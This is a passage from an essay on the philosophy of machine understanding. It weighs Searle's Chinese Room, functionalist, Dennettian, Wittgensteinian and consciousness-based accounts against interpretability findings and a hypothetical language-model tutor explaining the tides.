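The findings weaken one of Searle's later claims, that computation exists only relative to an observer who interprets it. SAM's programmers decided what its symbols stood for, but nobody did this for Othello-GPT, so researchers had to discover it. Linear probes largely failed when researchers first used them to label pieces as black or white, but worked when the labels were "mine" and "yours". When researchers then changed the model's internal state, it responded as that interpretation predicted. This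 shouldn't have happened if every interpretation were equally good. Searle could accept that the pattern is real and still deny that it is *about* Othello, since the same pattern would fit any other game with the same structure.

A functionalist has much more use for the evidence, because intervening on a state can show what it does. Block's machine, which stores every conversation in advance, would have no state for Texas that someone could replace with one for California to change its answers to many different questions. Claude seems to have many such states. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China", that one change altered the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Of 192 such swaps, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the predicted answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. A functionalist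 could reasonably say that Claude has part of what it takes to understand "France", and less of what it takes to understand number words, where the swaps usually failed.

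## Functional and authentic understanding

Saying that Claude has part of what it takes to understand "France" requires some idea of what it takes, and researchers don't agree about this. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the AI researcher Keyon Vafa says that his field is still trying to work out what it would mean for something to understand. *Machine understanding* (2026), an article in a cognitive science journal, treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and discusses how to specify that relation, the system and the target. Someone who claims that a chatbot understands the tides might mean the model or one conversation with it, and the sea itself or only what people write about it. They might also mean only that the chatbot can predict high water, or that it grasps why the water rises, as a person can.

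### Models of the tides

*About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) gives one of the more exact functional definitions. In this account, a phenomenon such as the tides consists of elements (the water, the Moon, the shape of the coast) and the relations among them, and it also has relations to other things, such as boats. An agent understands the phenomenon to the extent that its inner models represent the relevant elements completely and accurately. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and an agent can understand some aspects of a phenomenon much better than others. A sailor who knows to the minute when the harbour will be deep enough for his boat, but believes that the sea's breathing causes the tides, understands how the tides relate to boats but hardly anything about how they work.

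Thórisson and colleagues propose four abilities as evidence of understanding. Prediction is the crudest, because correlations are often enough for it. A printed tide table, for example, predicts high water very well. Achieving goals takes knowledge of causes. A captain can use the table to get over a sandbar, but an engineer who wants to dam the estuary has to know how the dam will change the tides, which records of past tides won't show. Explanation is better evidence still, since an agent may reach a goal through what they call "hacks" and "back doors". They think recreating the phenomenon is perhaps the strongest evidence, and cite Richard Feynman's remark that he didn't understand what he couldn't create. A couple can create a baby without knowing any embryology, but that wouldn't pass the test, which requires a model detailed enough to reproduce the phenomenon's essential features.

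An agent may do well on some of these and badly on others. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, suggested in 2023 that chatbots understand what they say in the way people understand quantum mechanics. Physicists can use the equations to make predictions without deeply understanding why the equations are what they are.

On this definition, understanding is a matter of how good the inner models are, and the four abilities are only evidence of it. A horse that answers by watching people's heads therefore does not understand arithmetic, however well it scores.

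Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a less demanding standard. On this account, an agent understands some property of a system if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, if stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the system, and if the model supports reliable predictions. A regularity counts as real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. For example, a tide table lists water heights, but the formula behind it, which adds together a few dozen regular waves, is much shorter and works for any date. A computer that ran the formula might therefore qualify as understanding the height of the water a little. Freeborn calls the account deliberately "thin" and doesn't offer it as an analysis of the ordinary word "understanding".

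Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured". It consists largely of locally reliable pieces, with few principles that the system can apply everywhere, and the system's internal variables often don't match the natural ones. This would explain why people wonder both how a system could do one thing without understanding and how the same system could fail at another if it understood anything. Freeborn also warns that a language model could understand language systematically without understanding the world, and that claims about each kind of understanding need their own evidence.

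Functionalists generally require more than correct behaviour. A behaviourist identifies pain with a tendency to groan and pull away, whereas a functionalist identifies it with an internal state that bodily damage typically causes and that the creature wants to be rid of. Functionalists can therefore agree with Searle that the Turing test relies too much on behaviour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Rey thinks that a person's states get their meaning from their computational organisation and their causal relations to the world. A conversation transcript, however good, wouldn't establish that a chatbot had either.

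None of these definitions requires consciousness. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* lists several other theorists who don't require it, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich in a 2019 essay.

### What a functional definition might leave out

Searle would say that such definitions leave out original intentionality, because a computer's model of the tides, like a printed tide table, is about the sea only for the people who use it. Fodor disagreed with Searle about a great deal, but he accepted the distinction between original and derived intentionality.

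However, some things seem to be about something without an interpreter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a photograph of Turing is still of Turing even if somebody takes it for a picture of another man. This is because light from Turing reached the camera. Nobody thinks the photograph understands anything, so authentic understanding must require more than being about something independently of interpreters. Searle also appears to require that a state with original intentionality be at least potentially conscious.

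Searle emphasised consciousness only later. In 2010 he described the Chinese Room argument as showing that running a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality", but the original story was about understanding Chinese. The man in the room is conscious throughout, so what he lacks isn't consciousness in general.

Terry Horgan, a philosopher who endorses Searle's later view, made the more specific proposal in 2013 that genuine original intentionality requires inner states with a felt character that is itself directed at something. Roughly, hearing "The tide is coming in" as a remark about the tide feels different from hearing it as noise, and the man in the room never has the corresponding experience in Chinese.

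But a person can have the feeling of understanding without the ability, or the reverse. Most people feel that they understand how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stranger case, in which somebody asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer "12", although you consciously seemed to hear and understand a question about 10 and 14. If experience determines what you understood, then you misunderstood the question and answered it correctly anyway, and this could go on all your life. It seems more natural to say that you understood the question and had an odd experience. Horgan could reply that the case is too far-fetched for our reactions to count for much, though people have said the same about Searle's room.

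The philosopher Cheryl Chen proposes a less private criterion, telling the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. We assume that someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain on her skin, and has perhaps been annoyed at forgetting her umbrella. People who have never left the desert can learn how tides work, so Chen can't mean that understanding something always requires having experienced it. If experience of some things is enough, her requirement resembles the robot reply, and a machine with the right history might meet it.

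Goals are another possibility. Thórisson and colleagues, who favour a functional account, hold that an event has meaning for an agent only if it could affect the agent's goals. The news that an airport gate has closed means one thing to a traveller already on the plane and another to one still running to the gate. They see no more meaning in a computer giving 2 as the square root of 4 than in rocks rolling down a hill, unless it matters to someone. A chatbot that predicts the tides perfectly but has no goals would have accurate models, but on this theory the tides would mean nothing to it.

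### Lemons in a cubist painting

Pepperell divides understanding into three kinds. Natural understanding is the human capacity, which depends on our brains. Artificial understanding is what machine learning systems on digital computers have now. Machine understanding would be the natural kind in a mechanical body, and he treats it as a goal for the future. (Most people would call whatever understanding a chatbot has "machine understanding", which is confusing.)

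To find out what natural understanding involves, Pepperell asks readers to look at a still life that Picasso painted in 1910. Someone new to cubism will probably see a more or less abstract pattern. He then shows the picture again with outlines around some glasses, a fruit bowl, a lemon and a key, after which the viewer can find at least some of them in the original. He thinks this involves more than labelling objects. The viewer holds several ideas in mind at once, including conflicting ones, such as that a patch of greyish-brown paint is a lemon and that it looks nothing like one. The viewer also joins these ideas into a whole, often with a flash of insight and some pleasure.

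He lists ten properties based on examples like this. Artificial understanding shares seven of them, at least superficially, including learning, reasoning and the use of context. It lacks consciousness, insight and reward, and he regards insight and reward as conscious experiences.

Pepperell's typology partly settles the question in his title by definition. If machine understanding has to be human-like, and human understanding is conscious, then an unconscious machine can't have it, whatever it can do. Insight and reward seem inessential even in people, though consciousness is a more serious candidate for a requirement. Pepperell accepts that we sometimes reach understanding by logical analysis, without a sudden insight. A student who works through the theory of tides line by line, bored throughout, may understand it better than a classmate who felt a thrill.

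### Other minds

The other minds reply starts from the fact that nobody has ever observed another person's understanding directly. We credit people with understanding because of what they say and do, so it seems inconsistent to deny it to a computer that says and does the same. Searle answered this reply in only a few sentences. He said the problem was what he is attributing to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He argued that what he is attributing can't be just computation and its output, because those can exist without the mental state.

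Searle is right that the evidence for something is different from the thing itself. Occasionally a surgical patient gets enough paralytic but too little anaesthetic, so she lies as still as any other patient but may feel everything. But Searle's answer also assumes that computation and output can occur without understanding, which is what the Chinese Room was supposed to prove, so his answer won't persuade anyone who already accepts the systems reply.

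His critics can also choose a harder case, the philosophers' "zombie", a creature that behaves exactly as we do but has no experiences. The paralysed patient's brain activity differs from that of unconscious patients, and she can complain afterwards. If understanding requires experience, zombies don't understand English, and you could never find out which of your friends did. But you learned the word "understand" from people who couldn't inspect your experiences and who corrected you based on what you said, so a difference that no behaviour or mechanism ever reveals seems to play no part in how we use the word.

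Searle would deny that behavior is enough to credit computers with understanding, since we know how they work. But if aliens arrived and talked with us, we would credit them with understanding long before anyone had examined their insides. Searle needs to explain what an examination could find that should change our minds. Saying that they have the wrong causal powers doesn't explain this, because he never identified the right ones.

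The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a problem about evolution. Natural selection can favour only what makes a difference to behaviour. If a creature that merely processed information would act just like one that understood, selection couldn't have favoured understanding, and it becomes puzzling that we have any. But evolution also produces traits it never selected for. Blood is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen, and the colour itself needn't have helped our ancestors. Understanding might similarly be a by-product of the kind of brain that evolution was able to build, though it would then be strange to value it so highly when it made no difference to what we do.

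Dennett rejects the distinction all this depends on, because he thinks no intentionality is original, including ours. When we say that a woman on the beach believes the tide is coming in, we are using a method for predicting her behavior, for example that she will move her towel. On his view, if the same method works on a chatbot, the chatbot has the only kind of intentionality there is. One might object that whoever makes the prediction must already have thoughts about the woman and her towel, and that those thoughts can't all depend on another predictor. Dennett could answer that the method would work on the woman whether or not anybody used it. That seems true, but it makes her belief a fact about her that doesn't depend on an interpreter, which is a large part of what people wanted from "original" intentionality.

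He has a better point against Searle's reliance on awareness. The man in the room isn't aware of what his symbols mean, but it doesn't follow that they mean nothing, because a state could have a meaning without anyone being conscious of it.

### A skill or a position

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that, in a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* accordingly treats understanding a language as a skill that anyone can observe. A teacher can find out whether a pupil can read by giving her texts she hasn't seen before, without looking at her brain.

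A system has to meet two conditions. First, it must perform truly linguistic tasks about as well as people do. An ape that presses the button marked "banana" to get a banana is not performing a linguistic task, because we can say what counts as success without mentioning language. Translating the word is a linguistic task, because success means producing a correct translation. Second, the system must adapt to new material and new tasks. If somebody translated Chinese into English perfectly but, even after training, couldn't answer a simple question about a Chinese text, we would suspect that she had memorised a great deal or was using a trick. This second condition also seems to exclude Block's machine, which cannot respond once a conversation leaves its list.

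These conditions don't include experience or brains. Searle might object that understanding requires the right brain processes. The paper replies that scientists could identify those processes only by first picking out people who understand, which they would do by observing what people can do. This is a good point about where the research has to start, but how we first recognise something need not settle what it is. People first picked out gold by its colour and weight, and later learned to reject things that merely looked like gold.

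The paper did not credit the models of 2022 with understanding, because they made mistakes that nobody who understood a language would make. BERT, for example, completed "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with nearly the same words. The paper predicted that future models would overcome this problem. Models that now translate, summarise and argue on request have a much stronger claim to the skill of understanding language, though a critic could still cite odd failures such as the answers about Adu's flower.

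Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also starts from Wittgenstein but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Fenoglio argues that using language fully means taking part in a practice in which others can challenge you, ask for your reasons and hold you responsible. If a chatbot gives the wrong time for high water, the user has to notice the mistake and bears the consequences if their boat runs aground. Fenoglio calls this criterion "positional" because no behaviour could satisfy it, however capable the model, although future institutions might conceivably give a machine such a position.

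Some things, such as the power to send people to prison, clearly depend on a person's position. A passer-by who has read every law book doesn't have that power, and a judge loses it when she retires. But she still understands the law as well as she did the day before, so understanding doesn't seem to depend on position. Fenoglio regards the question of whether models understand as secondary, and the criterion explains who is responsible for the stranded boat better than it explains understanding.

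### Does it take a brain?

Searle's demand for the causal powers of a brain relies on his contrast between simulating a thing and having it. This contrast is clear for rainstorms but less so for hearts, since an artificial heart pumps real blood even though it isn't made of heart tissue. Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is the real thing when only its organisation matters. Boden thought this was true of the brain, since what matters to psychology is the information the brain's chemistry carries.

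Research on consciousness could help to decide between functionalism and Searle's view, provided that understanding requires consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that anaesthetics remove consciousness by disrupting connections and the flow of information in the brain. Functionalism would gain support if consciousness depends on that flow, and Searle's view would if it depends on the biology of cells. Pepperell suspects that the way the brain uses energy may play a larger part than most researchers assume. He also doubts that present computers, which largely carry out instructions in sequence, can support the dense feedback loops that accompany consciousness in people. These are reasons to be cautious about claims that machines are conscious, but they count against a machine's understanding of the tides only for someone who already thinks that understanding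 has to be conscious.

### Does consciousness make understanding more robust?

Performance tests can provide evidence about one of Pepperell's claims. In 2022, he proposed that people are robust, generalise well, handle hard cases and appreciate meaning partly because they consciously experience the desire for insight, the joining of ideas and the reward. He suggested that machines fell short partly because they lacked these experiences.

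He gives two reasons. The first is that the prospect of a reward makes people devote effort and attention to a problem, which also helps them learn for next time. The second is that the brain activity that accompanies consciousness can combine many different states without erasing the differences between them. In one study he cites, researchers sent a magnetic pulse into people's brains and could reliably tell different levels of consciousness apart by measuring the complexity of the response.

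Neither reason shows that experience itself provides the benefit. The pulse study connects consciousness with a pattern of brain activity, and a machine might have whatever is useful in that pattern without experiencing anything. The evidence about reward points slightly the other way. Pepperell describes an experiment in which people looked for a word that goes with three others, as "cheese" goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". The prospect of a reward motivated people even when the cue for it was subliminal, and the researchers argued that a subliminal cue helped performance by leaving conscious attention free. If so, the cue worked better because people weren't conscious of it.

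The tests with altered false-belief stories and new mathematical problems indicate that systems have also become more robust and better at generalising since 2022. This counts against Pepperell's explanation of why machines did badly, because developers seem to have removed many of the failures with larger models and further training. It doesn't refute what he says about people, just as aeroplanes don't refute the claim that birds fly by flapping their wings.

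A defender could save the explanation by saying that the improved systems have become conscious, but the only evidence offered for their consciousness would be the improvement it was supposed to explain. That claim would also be hard to reconcile with Pepperell's doubts about computer hardware.

A defender could more reasonably say that the remaining gaps are the ones that matter, but would then have to specify in advance which failures will last until a machine is conscious. Otherwise the defender could narrow the hypothesis every time a failure disappears. One could also compare two networks that differ only in whether they have a global workspace of the kind researchers have proposed building into them. If the network with the workspace coped better with unfamiliar problems, Pepperell's idea would gain some support, though the benefit might come from the architecture rather than from any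 experience.

The safest course is to drop the claims about performance and keep only the claim about authentic appreciation of meaning. Test scores could then no longer count against the hypothesis, but it would also stop explaining them, and Pepperell's position would become much like Horgan's.

### The tutor

Suppose a language model is teaching a girl about the tides. She asks why there are two high tides a day when the Moon is only on one side of the Earth. The model explains that the Moon pulls the near side of the Earth more strongly than the centre, and the centre more strongly than the far side, so the water bulges both towards the Moon and away from it. She asks what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away, and the model correctly answers that the Moon's effect on the tides would fall to about an eighth. It does equally well when teachers reword the questions, add irrelevant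 facts or invent planets with two moons. Researchers have found an internal state that corresponds to the Moon's distance, and when they change it, the model's explanation changes as it should. Suppose also that nobody can find a shortcut the model uses to produce its answers.

| Position | Does the tutor understand the tides? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Thórisson and colleagues | Yes, to a high degree | Finding that its models omit or distort something important |
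| Freeborn | Yes, though perhaps in fragments | Predictions that fail outside familiar cases |
| Functionalists such as Rey | Yes, if its states also have the right causal links to the world | Finding that the links or the organisation are missing |
| Dennett | Yes, in the only sense there is | Finding that treating it as a believer doesn't predict what it does |
| Understanding as a skill | Yes | Mistakes that no competent person would make |
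| Fenoglio | It has no standing of its own to make claims about them | Institutions that make it answerable for what it says |
| Searle | No, if it has only its program to thank | Finding that its hardware has causal powers equal to a brain's |
| Horgan | Not without the right kind of experience | Good evidence that it has such experience |
| Pepperell | Only artificially | Good evidence of conscious, human-like understanding |

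The people who answer "yes" know roughly how to look for the evidence that would change their minds, and according to the description of the tutor, researchers have looked for most of it. Searle and Horgan would accept the whole description as true but would still want to know something else, and there is no agreed way yet to find that out.

This doesn't affect whether Maya should believe what the tutor tells her about the Moon. It might affect what she owes the tutor, if the tutor can have experiences. But a creature can have experiences without understanding the tides, as most fish presumably do.

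Suppose that over a weekend engineers move the tutor's program to new hardware that has whatever powers Searle thought neurons have. On Monday the tutor gives the same explanations for the same computational reasons. A functionalist would say that nothing relevant has changed. Searle might have to say that the tutor began to understand the tides over the weekend, although neither Maya nor anyone who studied its program could tell.
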